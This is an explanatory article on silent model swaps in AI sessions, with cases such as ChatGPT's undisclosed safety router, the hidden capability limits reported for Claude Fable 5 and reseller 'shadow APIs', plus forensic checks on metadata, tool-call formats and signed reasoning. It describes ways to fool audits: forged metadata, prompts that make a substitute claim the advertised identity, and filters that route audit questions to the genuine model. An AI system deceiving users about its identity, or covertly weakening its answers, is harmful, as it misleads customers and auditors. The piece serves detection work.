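# Silent model swaps within a session: the traces they leave and how to read them

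## What a silent model swap is and what it leaves in the record

A model swap happens when one AI model replaces another partway through a conversation or an automated task. The models are large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. Companies that run them usually offer several, at different prices and levels of ability, and one can take over from another between two messages. The swap is silent if nobody tells the user and nothing in the record marks it. The record then shows the output of both models under one name, and anyone who later suspects a swap must work out from the record whether the model changed, and where.

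Many model swaps are announced. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude users, describes what happens when a safety check on Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 sends a request to a less capable model. The user gets a notice, the answer carries a label naming the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Without the notice and label, the user would have little evidence of the swap except the answers themselves.

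### How a session works

A session is one continuous conversation, or one run of an automated agent. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the session's history goes to it again at each call. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history every time. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way. Both companies can also store the history on their servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has no memory of earlier calls. When a developer chains responses this way, OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

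A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let xₜ be the user's message at turn t, yₜ the answer, Hₜ the history up to that point and Mₜ the model that answers. Then

yₜ = Mₜ(Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and Hₜ is Hₜ₋₁ with xₜ and yₜ added at the end.

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that change models between tasks, writes the history in much the same form. The model has a subscript because every request specifies which model should answer it. A swap is any turn at which Mₜ differs from Mₜ₋₁, and the developer's software can cause one by changing one field of the request.

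The history H has no field for the model's name. Each entry consists of a role, user or assistant, and content. In Anthropic's example, the response includes the model's name, but the next request repeats only the role and content of that response and leaves out the name. The guide also points out that earlier assistant turns don't have to come from Claude. After a swap, the later model therefore receives the earlier model's answers where its own would be, and continues as if it had written them.

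In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model answer a series of questions about a passage and a second model answer the last question. Although the passage was still in the history, the second model sometimes kept the first model's interpretation, such as whom a pronoun referred to, instead of going back to the passage.

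Agents work on the same principle, but their records contain more. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as those for opening files, running programs and searching the web. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the tool calls and stores the results. The trajectory is the record of the run, with the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives nearly the same definitions and lists "transcript" and "trace" as other names for the trajectory. A single user request can set off dozens or hundreds of model calls, and a swap can happen between any two of them while the harness stays the same.

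### A session with two authors

Suppose the manager of a small theatre asks an assistant that can open files and run short programs to analyze a season's ticket sales. For turns 1 to 4, the assistant runs on the model the service advertises, the claimed model. It adds up the months, finds a performance that the box office entered twice, asks which entry to keep and writes a summary. After turn 4, the service switches the session to a cheaper model, the substitute. The request for turn 5 contains the first four questions and answers, the tool calls and their results, and a new question about weekday sales, but no mention of the switch. The manager doesn't notice it and ends the session after turn 8.

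| On the page | Turns 1–4 | Turns 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in the response data | The claimed model | The substitute, unless the service overwrites the name |
| Identifiers of the tool calls | One pattern of letters and digits | Another pattern |
| Writing | Short paragraphs, few lists | Much the same in turn 5, then more bullet points and an offer of further help |
| Working habits | Opens the file first and checks each total by a second route | Calculates at once and checks nothing |
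| Ability | Finds the double entry | Counts refunded tickets as sales in turn 7 |
| Stated identity | Nobody asks | Gives the claimed model's name when the manager asks in turn 8 |

Real records are rarely this clear. The substitute model has four of the earlier model's answers to continue from and tends to match their style, so the change in style may appear late or be barely noticeable. Two models from the same company would probably share a pattern of identifiers. The refunds may also simply have been a harder problem than the double entry.

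*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) gives a commercial reason for relays, firms that resell access to other companies' models, to swap models after turn 4. Each request includes all earlier answers, so late turns cost far more than early ones. The request at turn t includes t − 1 answers, so eight turns send 28 answers as input, 22 of them in turns 5 to 8. If all answers are equally long and the questions short, those last four turns account for 79% of the input. Tian measured the same share of input tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill, in a set of eight-turn dialogues. Swapping models after turn 4 cut the bill by 52–61%. By then, the customer has also had four genuine answers to judge the service by.

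### Patterns of switching, and the reasons for them

The theatre session contains a downshift, a switch to a weaker and cheaper model. An escalation is a switch to a stronger and more expensive one. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied both in programming agents, using two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. According to the paper, users escalate when the cheap model struggles and downshift once the hard thinking seems complete.

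Several programming tools have a command for switching models mid-session, so the user knows about the switch and it is not silent in the strict sense. But in the standard handover that Ganz and colleagues tested, the later model receives the whole trajectory word for word, and no message announces the change. To a colleague who opens that trajectory a month later, it looks the same as a silent swap. How visible the change is depends on the pair of models. On the tasks Ganz and colleagues used to study escalation, Haiku working alone averaged 80 steps and Opus 31, whereas Luna averaged 14 and Sol 17.

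A single downshift or escalation leaves one boundary, and the reader can compare everything before it with everything after. A swap is harder to catch when another model answers a single message and the first then returns, because the reader has only one suspect answer to compare with those around it. Choi and colleagues allow for such returns in their definition of a swap. Safety routing can also produce them. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature that passes declined requests to another model. For about an hour afterwards, the interface sends later requests with the feature switched on straight to the model that took over. Anthropic promises this only as a best effort, so the requested model may return at any turn.

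With random mixing, there is no single point in the record where one model replaces the other. Tian simulated a relay that gives each later turn to the substitute with a fixed probability. At a probability of one quarter, eight such turns contain two substituted answers on average, but about one in ten eight-turn stretches contains none. A reader may be able to tell that some answers came from the substitute, but will struggle to identify which ones.

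Operators switch models for several reasons:

- **Safety routing:** a classifier declines a request to one model, and another model answers it.
- **Overload:** an operator can send requests elsewhere when a model has no free capacity, although Anthropic's fallback feature does not do this and returns the error to the developer.
- **Cost:** a cheaper model can often finish work that a dearer one has begun.
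- **Resale fraud:** a relay charges for the claimed model and pockets the difference when a cheaper one answers.

Khraishi and colleagues add upgrades, which can catch a conversation halfway through.

### Who reads the traces

The substitute model's input includes the earlier model's text, tool calls and tool results. It does not include the response data that named the earlier model, and it may not include the earlier model's reasoning. Newer Claude models return their reasoning in signed blocks, and Anthropic's guide to preserved thinking explains that the interface drops any block the current model cannot read. The later model then has the earlier model's conclusions without the reasoning behind them. The developer can request a report of what was dropped, which lists a change of model as the reason.

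If the original model returns, it has no memory of writing turns 1 to 4, and the substitute's answers appear in the history under the same assistant role as its own. Its one advantage over the substitute is that it can compare the rest of the history with turns written in its own style.

The remaining reader is a person or program outside the session, such as the user, an auditor or a monitoring tool. This reader can take the history up to a suspect turn, send it to the claimed model again and compare the new answer with the original, which neither model ordinarily does while answering. Other checks depend on how much of the record the reader has.

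Someone with a copied chat has only the text. A developer who calls the model company's API directly also has metadata (the model's name, token counts, a message identifier and the reason the answer stopped). Whoever runs the harness also has the raw request, which contains the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the tool definitions, the settings and the exact history.

This ladder fails when a relay sits between the customer and the model. The customer sends the relay a raw request that names the claimed model, and the relay sends a second raw request to whichever model answers. The customer has only the first. The metadata also come back through the relay, which can forge them, so Tian assumes an auditor who has only text.

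### Changes that are not swaps

A model can change its behaviour in mid-session and still be the same model. The test is whether the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, produce the answer. Five changes leave the choice of model alone, and each can mimic a swap:

- **Reasoning effort** governs how much the model works through before it answers. Anthropic lets developers change it for later turns of a session on some Claude models.
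- **Sampling** settings govern how much chance enters into the choice of each next word.
- **Numerical precision** is the number of digits with which the computer stores the weights; an operator can round them to save memory.
- **The system prompt** can acquire new instructions about tone, format or tools.
- **Compaction** replaces a long history by a summary so that it fits the model's input, and the model then no longer has its own earlier wording to continue from.

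Whether reduced precision counts as a swap is debatable. A customer who pays for a model at full precision and gets a rounded copy may well feel cheated, even though no other model has answered. Tian treats this as a matter for the contract and says an auditor should decide beforehand whether to verify the model or its exact configuration, because different tests suit each. Compaction can also coincide with a real swap. Ganz and colleagues tried handovers in which the outgoing or incoming model first wrote a summary, so a summary in a trajectory is not evidence for or against a change of model.

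### Five kinds of trace

Silent swaps can be detected because models have fingerprints, which are regularities in their output that a reader or a program can use to identify them. Some of the traces below come from these fingerprints and others from the system around the model, and the traces vary widely in strength.

1. **Labels and technical formats**, such as model names and tool-call identifiers. These can settle the question if the reader trusts whoever wrote them. From a relay with a motive to cheat they are worth very little.
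2. **Statements of identity.** This is the weakest kind. Tian found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and a system prompt of the sort a relay might use made every substitute claim to be the claimed model.
3. **Writing style**, formatting included. Classifiers can name the model behind a text with high accuracy in fresh conversations, but the later model's imitation of the earlier one blurs the very passage in dispute.
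4. **Tool use and working habits**, with depth of reasoning among them. In the shopping tasks of Choi and colleagues the larger of two Qwen models mentioned verification more often than the smaller, a difference that a trajectory preserves. Habits, too, partly carry over with the history.
5. **Ability.** A sudden blunder is what users tend to notice, and it has many innocent explanations. The score after a swap is also not simply the later model's usual score: in one test of instruction-following by Khraishi and colleagues, inheriting another model's conversation moved the success rate by anything from −8 to +13 percentage points.

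## Known cases of unannounced switching and how they came to light

Of the cases below, only ChatGPT's safety router is a silent swap that the company confirmed. Among the others, one company weakened its model's answers without changing the model, one allegation remains unresolved, and some resellers probably sold one model under another's name from the first message.

### ChatGPT's safety router

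In September 2025, OpenAI began rerouting some ChatGPT messages from the model the user had chosen to a stricter one. This affected users of several models, including GPT-4o, an older model with a loyal following. Early that month, OpenAI had already published a plan, summarized by the site LLMBase, to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking and o3, whatever model the user had selected. But the news site The Decoder reported that ChatGPT showed no notice when it rerouted a message.

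Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users couldn't turn the routing off and had no clear sign of when it happened. On 27 September, users began to post the technical data behind GPT-4o's answers, which provided evidence that another model had written them. Complaints about the answers didn't prove this on their own.

The next day, a user who writes as Lex published a detailed version, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), which examined 48 exchanges in which the chosen model was GPT-5. In the exchanges that the router had redirected, the model-name field contained "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented, and another field recorded that an "autoswitcher" was on. In one pair of messages, GPT-5 answered when Lex asked ChatGPT to distil its last reply, but the safety model answered when Lex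 praised the reply and called the model by a pet name before making the same request.

That is good evidence that harmless messages could trigger the router. Lex also concludes that the router polices emotional attachment to the model. The data can't establish this, because the two messages differ in both the praise and the pet name, and the write-up doesn't give the number of affectionate messages that stayed on GPT-5. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the rule the router followed.

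On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI was testing a system that could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. The system chose a model separately for each message, and the change was temporary. Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. His statement did not mention gpt-5-chat-safety or another hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", and the evidence for both names comes from users. The Decoder linked the second model to requests for something possibly illegal.

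The promise to name the model when asked is of limited use because a user has to suspect a switch before asking, and the router chooses a model afresh for the question itself. If the safety model answers a sad message and GPT-4o answers the question that follows, a truthful reply would name GPT-4o as the active model, and the user would not learn which model wrote the earlier answer. A label on each answer would avoid this problem. An earlier report in The Decoder showed a similar feature in ChatGPT, where hovering over the "Regenerate" button displayed the model used. Its later report, however, said that safety switches became obvious only to users who asked.

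OpenAI kept the system and, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, gave itself 120 days to improve it. In October it announced that it would send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*.

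### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with some restrictions that were visible to users and one that was not. The visible ones relied on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic announced these model swaps in its launch post, promised to inform users every time, and estimated that they would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

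The hidden restriction applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as work on training infrastructure. Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, a long safety document published with the model. According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would give less effective help rather than fall back to a different model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* includes the methods Anthropic listed: changing the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added inside the model while it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights.

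Whether this was a model swap depends on the method. Changing the prompt or adding a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so the same model gives a worse answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, if only slightly, and someone could reasonably call the result a different model. Anthropic gave these methods as examples, so an outsider can't tell which one affected a given answer. The label on the answer wouldn't have helped either, since it was presumably "Fable 5" in every case.

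Critics found this in the system card rather than inferring it from a suspicious answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* noted that the passage was on page 13. The backlash began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy appalling, and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic had estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the share would be far higher for someone who works on training infrastructure all day.

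On 10 June, Anthropic told Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. In a fuller statement from its developer account, which Willison also reproduced, the company promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. It said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could target one more narrowly and ship it sooner. The change therefore replaced covert weakening, which usually isn't a swap, with an announced swap.

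Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. The changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards for AI development, and the main text now describes a fallback with a notice. App users learn which model handled their request. Developers who call the model directly get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have opted in to automatic fallback. If they have, the response data record the change.

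Accounts differ on what Anthropic had announced from the start. Goldman's report, the launch post and the original system card all say that users would be told about the cybersecurity and biology reroutes. Goldman and the system card contrast these with the hidden AI-development measure, which the launch post does not mention. Other coverage is less clear about the distinction. Constellation Research presented the visible switch to Opus 4.8 as a response to the backlash, and the Japanese site Timewell put the reroutes under a headline about "quietly downgrading" the model. The launch post shows that Anthropic's stated policy from the start was to tell users about the cybersecurity and biology reroutes, but it doesn't prove that every notice appeared.

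Even announced reroutes can distort evaluation results. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. An evaluator who scores those answers with the rest is measuring a mixture of two models. The substitute has also changed over time. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while its current help page still names Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. An auditor therefore needs the date of the session and the subject of the request to know which substitute to look for.

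### The allegation about Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which developers use through a program called the client. In July 2026, an allegation emerged that the client could switch models without showing the notice Anthropic had promised. In June, Constellation Research had quoted a passage in which Anthropic listed Claude Code among the products that would show the notice and label. Anthropic still makes the same promise on its help page and acknowledges no fault in the client there. The claim remains an allegation unless Anthropic confirms it.

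Client code may contain a path that changes the model without notice, even if no session has ever taken it. To show that a session did, a developer would need its response data, containing a different model's name, and a record of what the screen displayed. A user who has turned automatic switching off could provide stronger evidence. According to the help page, a blocked request then pauses the conversation, so an answer from Opus when the user had not selected it would contradict that page. A switch could also show up in the charges, because Anthropic bills the Opus answer separately at Opus's rates.

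A developer may also be puzzled by a switch that the client announced. The safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the agent opens can trigger a switch that nothing in the developer's own message explains. A sudden decline in Claude Code also does not always involve another model. Goldman mentions an earlier wave of complaints in 2026, when developers blamed worse performance on changes Anthropic had quietly made to the tool.

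### Resellers that deliver another model

Many people buy access to AI models from resellers because the official service is too expensive or isn't available in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access under their own credentials, get around regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send requests. The services told customers that they were getting the official model.

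The researchers first looked for such services in papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used commercial models, 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the addresses of these APIs, which led them to others. In all, they found 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

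They tested three of the services, labelled A, E and H, on eight models each, for a total of 24 combinations. Their main tool was LLMmap, a program that asks a model a set of carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were at least 25% further from the reference than the official service's answers were.

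| Model sold | Closest match, service A | Closest match, service E | Closest match, service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same, but distant | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same, but distant | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
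| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same, but distant | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

False alarms can't account for all 11 flagged combinations. Zhang and colleagues also ran LLMmap on services they had built themselves, where they knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged 3% of cases without a substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, it would be expected to flag about one of the 24 combinations if none involved a substitution.

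But the 11 mismatches are not equally suspicious. A small open model in place of GPT-5 looks like fraud. In four of the 11, however, the match was a larger or newer relative of the model on sale, such as GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini, and it is hard to see what a reseller would gain from that. The researchers' test services included one that served Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gemini 2.0 Flash, so LLMmap had shown some ability to tell those two apart. The test services did not include the GPT pairs, and LLMmap may have confused those closely related models.

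On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash service scored 83.82%, while all three resellers scored about 37%. The scores alone would suggest that the resellers were using another model, but LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The researchers could not determine the cause.

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of which model is behind a service, but not as proof of that or of the seller's intent to deceive. They did not contact the resellers, for fear that the services would change their behaviour, so they have no admission to corroborate the test results. They also did not look for swaps within a session. LLMmap compares a service's answers to test questions with those of known models, and does not track changes of model during a conversation. Tian simulated a relay that serves the promised model for four turns and then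 switches to another. This fraud is plausible, but Zhang's study offers no direct evidence of it.

### What settled the cases

Ordinary conversation text settled none of these cases. Complaints about ChatGPT's answers were not enough, and OpenAI confirmed the routing only after users found a model's name in the technical data. Anthropic disclosed the hidden measure in Fable 5 in its own document, and labels and metadata probably would not have revealed it. The Claude Code case remains unresolved. The reseller study came closest to settling a case from text, but it used answers to questions the researchers chose and compared them with a library of known models, neither of which is available to a user with one odd conversation.

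AI Productivity's *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a shared conversation in which Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, said it was Claude. Moonshot may have passed the request to Anthropic's model, or Kimi may have picked up the name from Claude's answers in its training data. The conversation would look the same in either case, so its text can't show which happened. Moonshot has since been accused of silently forwarding users' requests to Claude and displaying the answers as Kimi's. Timewell reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear and that Moonshot had earlier denied distillation, which is a different charge. Forwarding would leave request logs at both companies, and those could settle the matter.

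These cases are a biased sample. They became known because somebody found a field that revealed the switch, read a system card or paid for an audit. A silent swap that left traces only in the writing would be the hardest to prove and the least likely to appear on any list, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common such swaps are.

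## Checking the record for labels, formats and statements of identity

The easiest check is to look in the record for any indication of which model wrote each answer. This was enough in the ChatGPT case, where a model name in the technical data revealed the router. How far to trust such a mark depends on who wrote it and whether an intermediary (a relay, or gateway software between the customer and the provider) can change it. Where the mark goes also matters, because some marks stay in the log and others are sent back to the model with the conversation history.

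| Mark | Who writes it | Does it go back with the next request? | Can an intermediary change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, token counts | The provider's server | No, it stays in the response log | Yes |
| Marker of an Anthropic fallback | The server or Anthropic's client library | Sometimes | Yes |
| Tool-call identifier | Usually the provider's server | Yes, with the call and its result | Yes, if it changes both |
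| Layout of the tool call | The provider's interface, or a harness that rewrites it | Yes, in a format the next provider accepts | Yes |
| Signed or encrypted reasoning | The provider's server | Yes, but the next model may be unable to read it | It can delete a signature but not forge a valid one |
| Statement of identity | The model, often on instructions from the system prompt | Yes, as ordinary text | Yes |

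### The model name and the usage data

For a developer who calls the provider directly, the best evidence is the model name in the response. Anthropic defines it as the model that produced the message, even if the developer requested a different one. Developers can still misread it in a few ways.

The worst labeling error involves streaming, where the answer arrives in pieces as the model writes it. If a safety classifier stops Claude Fable 5 halfway through a streamed answer, the first piece has already listed Fable 5 as the model, and a fallback model continues from the partial text. A marker in the content identifies both models where the switch happens, and a usage list at the end records each attempt. A log that keeps only the first piece misses both records and attributes the whole answer to Fable 5.

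Later turns that Anthropic routes straight to the fallback model have no marker, because no model declined them. A search for markers therefore shows where the switch began but not how long it lasted. To find out how long, the reader needs the model name and usage list from every response. A session rebuilt from its final request can look as if one model wrote all of it. That request contains the whole conversation but not the response data, and Anthropic's client library removes the markers it added itself before sending the history again.

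The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, records which model served each generation. The code editor Zed, by contrast, once had a bug that kept it from saving a thread's chosen model with the thread. Maki fixed the bug in *Strip broken thinking blocks from Anthropic requests (#48548)*. Before the fix, someone who reopened an old thread could have continued it on a different model, with no saved choice to compare it against.

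Token counts can also reveal a swap. Providers keep a processed copy of a session's opening, called a cache, to avoid reprocessing it at every call. Each cache works with only one model, so the first call after a swap should reuse no cached tokens. The blog essay *Model Routing Enters Agent Sessions* points out that Anthropic lists a changed model among the causes of a cache miss. A sudden fall to zero in the count of cached tokens is therefore a good place to look for a boundary. It doesn't prove a swap, though, because a change of reasoning effort can have the same effect, as can a pause that outlasts the cache, which Anthropic keeps for five minutes or an hour.

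Sometimes the settings in a request are incompatible with the model named in the log. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's API rejects any request to Claude Opus 5.5 that turns reasoning off or sets an unusual sampling temperature. If a log shows such a request and a successful answer under the name Opus 5.5, something between the customer and Anthropic must have changed either the request or the name. An auditor should first rule out the ordinary explanation, which is that a gateway removed the settings the model doesn't accept.

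### Tool calls in two formats

When the theatre manager asks about weekday sales, the model has to open the ticket file. Here is how that call would look from an Anthropic model in turn 4, with a shortened identifier:

```json
{"type": "tool_use",
 "id": "toolu_01D7FL",
 "name": "read_file",
 "input": {"path": "tickets.csv"}}
```

And here is the call from a Google model in turn 5:

```json
{"functionCall": {
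   "name": "read_file",
   "args": {"path": "tickets.csv"}},
 "thoughtSignature": "..."}
```

The two calls differ in format but not in working habits, since both models chose the same tool and the same file. Anthropic puts the arguments under "input", while Google puts them under "args". Only the Anthropic call has an identifier beginning with "toolu_", and only the Google call has a thought signature attached to the call itself.

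If both layouts appear in the raw responses of one session, they came from two different interfaces. This is strong evidence of a swap between providers, because a Claude model doesn't produce Google's format by chance, as it might produce bullet points. But a change of host can also change the layout without a change of model, since several companies can serve the same model, each through its own interface.

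The format check is nearly useless for detecting a switch between models from the same provider's family. Claude models share the tool-call format described above, so a switch from Sonnet 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 does not change the layout or the pattern of identifiers. At the list prices in Tian's study, that switch would cut a dishonest reseller's token costs by 95%.

### What the harness does to the format

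Anthropic's and Google's layouts for tool calls seldom appear together in the history that a later model receives. Google's interface requires Google's format, so the harness has to translate earlier Anthropic calls before sending them. Identifiers are more likely to survive because they are just strings that link each result to its call, and a harness can copy them unchanged. A "toolu_" identifier in a history sent to a Google model suggests that Claude made the call.

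Many gateways convert every provider's output to one common format, which removes the break in format. But conversion can also create breaks. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives developers one interface to many companies' models, renamed the field that carries Claude's reasoning signature from "signature_delta" to "signature", according to the release notes for *v1.63.0*. A log that spans this upgrade shows a clean change of format even though the same Claude model is answering throughout. The same break would appear in every other session at the time of the upgrade, so comparing a few sessions should show that the upgrade caused it.

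Gemini 3 models need a signature with earlier tool calls, and a call from another provider's model won't have one. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* lets developers use the placeholder "skip_thought_signature_validator" in its place, but only as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse. It gives transferring history from another model as an example of when to use the placeholder, so finding it in a raw request is a good sign of a swap. However, some client programs insert it wherever a signature is missing, including in calls that Gemini made itself. Others turn the old calls into plain text instead.

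Models produce odd formats too. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* warns that Claude Opus 5, with reasoning turned off, occasionally writes a tool call as text in its answer. The call never runs, and the text stays in the history and affects later turns. An auditor could easily mistake this for a swap to a model that can't use the harness's tools correctly.

### Signed reasoning

Many models reason before they answer, and the large providers return at least part of that reasoning in a form that only their servers can read. Each Claude reasoning block contains a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Any readable text beside it is a summary written by a different model, so it is a poor sample of the answering model's style.

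Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted field, which developers must return exactly as they received it when Gemini 3 calls tools. OpenAI calls its version a reasoning item. The forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* reproduces OpenAI's technical definition, in which each item has an identifier and a field for encrypted content.

Claude's signatures are useful to an auditor because a relay can't forge them. Anthropic's server rejects altered or truncated signatures. A relay that substitutes a non-Claude model can omit the signatures or make up strings that look like them, but the server will reject the made-up strings if the customer sends them to Anthropic directly.

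A signature can also show a switch between Claude models, because each model can read only some other models' blocks. Mostly, a higher-tier model can read a lower-tier model's blocks but not the reverse. On Anthropic's own interface, for example, Opus 5.5 can read the reasoning of Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet 5.5 can't read that of Opus 5.5. A switch from Opus to Sonnet therefore drops the earlier reasoning, and Anthropic's report of dropped blocks labels this "model_binding_mismatch". The label "prefix_binding_mismatch" means that someone changed the earlier conversation, and isn't evidence of a swap. A switch from Sonnet to Opus keeps the reasoning and produces neither label, so an empty report doesn't prove that the model stayed the same.

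These rules also suggest a test for resold access. If a reseller advertises Fable 5.1 but an auditor suspects the model is really Opus 5.5, the auditor can send the session, including its signed blocks, to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own interface and check which blocks the server drops. Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the server should drop genuine Fable 5.1 blocks for that reason, but not blocks that Opus 5.5 wrote. Sending the session to Fable 5.1 wouldn't distinguish the two, because Fable 5.1 can read both models' reasoning.

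The test follows from Anthropic's documentation, but it would need a published trial before anyone relied on it. Anthropic restricts the reasoning of Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the account that created it and accounts linked to that one, so an outside auditor who sends in a reseller's blocks from these models will see them dropped whether or not the reseller cheated. A valid signature also authenticates only the reasoning and the conversation before it, so the answer that follows could still come from somewhere else.

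There is less evidence on the other providers. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving a model its earlier reasoning items. In the forum thread *Using previous_response_id fails when swapping from reasoning -> non-reasoning models*, a developer reported switching between two reasoning models and getting an error that only the model that generated such items could take them as input. If that rule still applies, a harness has to remove the old reasoning before every swap. The rule may no longer apply, since the documentation for OpenRouter, a gateway, now describes a setting that controls which returned reasoning an OpenAI model can use.

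Google has made switching models easier in its newer Interactions interface. Schmid, announcing Google's guide to thought signatures, told developers to pass along the old blocks when they change models and let Google's servers handle the rest. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a successful request whether the model changed.

### Reasoning that goes missing

A record may contain signed reasoning through turn 4 and none in turn 5. A substitute that doesn't reason would produce that pattern, but so would an easy question, because current Claude models skip reasoning when a request looks simple. They also return none when the developer forces a tool call. If a harness switches reasoning on or off partway through a series of tool calls, Anthropic's server silently turns it off for that request. An empty text field is even weaker evidence of a swap, because newer Claude models hide the summary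 by default and still return the signature.

One missing block is therefore weak evidence. It is more suspicious if signatures stop at one turn and never return, even on hard questions, while the settings in the raw requests stay the same.

Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 make tool calls that look alike, but progress notes can also help tell them apart. Sonnet 5.5 can write short notes between tool calls, and Anthropic's list of models with this feature doesn't include Haiku 5.5. If the notes stop after turn 4, a switch to Haiku would explain it, but so would a long chain of tool calls or a higher effort setting, since Anthropic says that models write fewer notes in both cases.

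Sometimes the record still contains earlier reasoning that the model no longer receives. Later answers may then show no awareness of why the session took a certain direction, and a reader might mistake this for a model swap. Older Claude models, including every Haiku up to 4.5, lose the reasoning from previous turns whenever the user sends a new message. Changing accounts during a Claude Code session can also drop it. A forum commenter, jumploops, built a tool to inspect OpenAI requests and saw past reasoning disappear between user turns. The commenter quoted OpenAI's documentation to show that this was intended, but said OpenAI may have changed it since.

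### What a model says about itself

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is, but models get this wrong even when nobody has interfered. The DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of Tian's fresh conversations, even though it was the right model, answering through DeepSeek's official interface.

Such an answer is weak evidence of a swap. Suppose a DeepSeek customer thinks there is a 10% chance that an OpenAI model has taken over, and the model then says it is ChatGPT. Even if an OpenAI model would always say this, a DeepSeek session with no swap would also say it 64% of the time, so the chance of a swap rises only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64), or about 15%.

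The right name is no more reassuring, because a system prompt can supply it, as it did for every substitute in Tian's experiment. If a relay uses such a prompt, a correct answer is just as likely after a swap as before it, so the customer's 10% estimate doesn't change.

A relay can hide a swap even better by recognizing identity questions. Tian trained a simple text classifier on these and other common audit questions. It caught 98% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of real user requests. A relay with such a filter could send "Which model are you?" to the claimed model, pass on a truthful answer and return to the substitute for the next message. Hiding the audit question in a natural request cut the detection rate to 46%, but the model still gives whatever answer the system prompt specifies.

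A stated knowledge cutoff, the date given in a model's output as the end of its training data, has much the same weakness. The date can come from the system prompt, and two models may share a cutoff. If the earlier model's reply in turn 2 included a date, the later model may repeat it from the conversation history.

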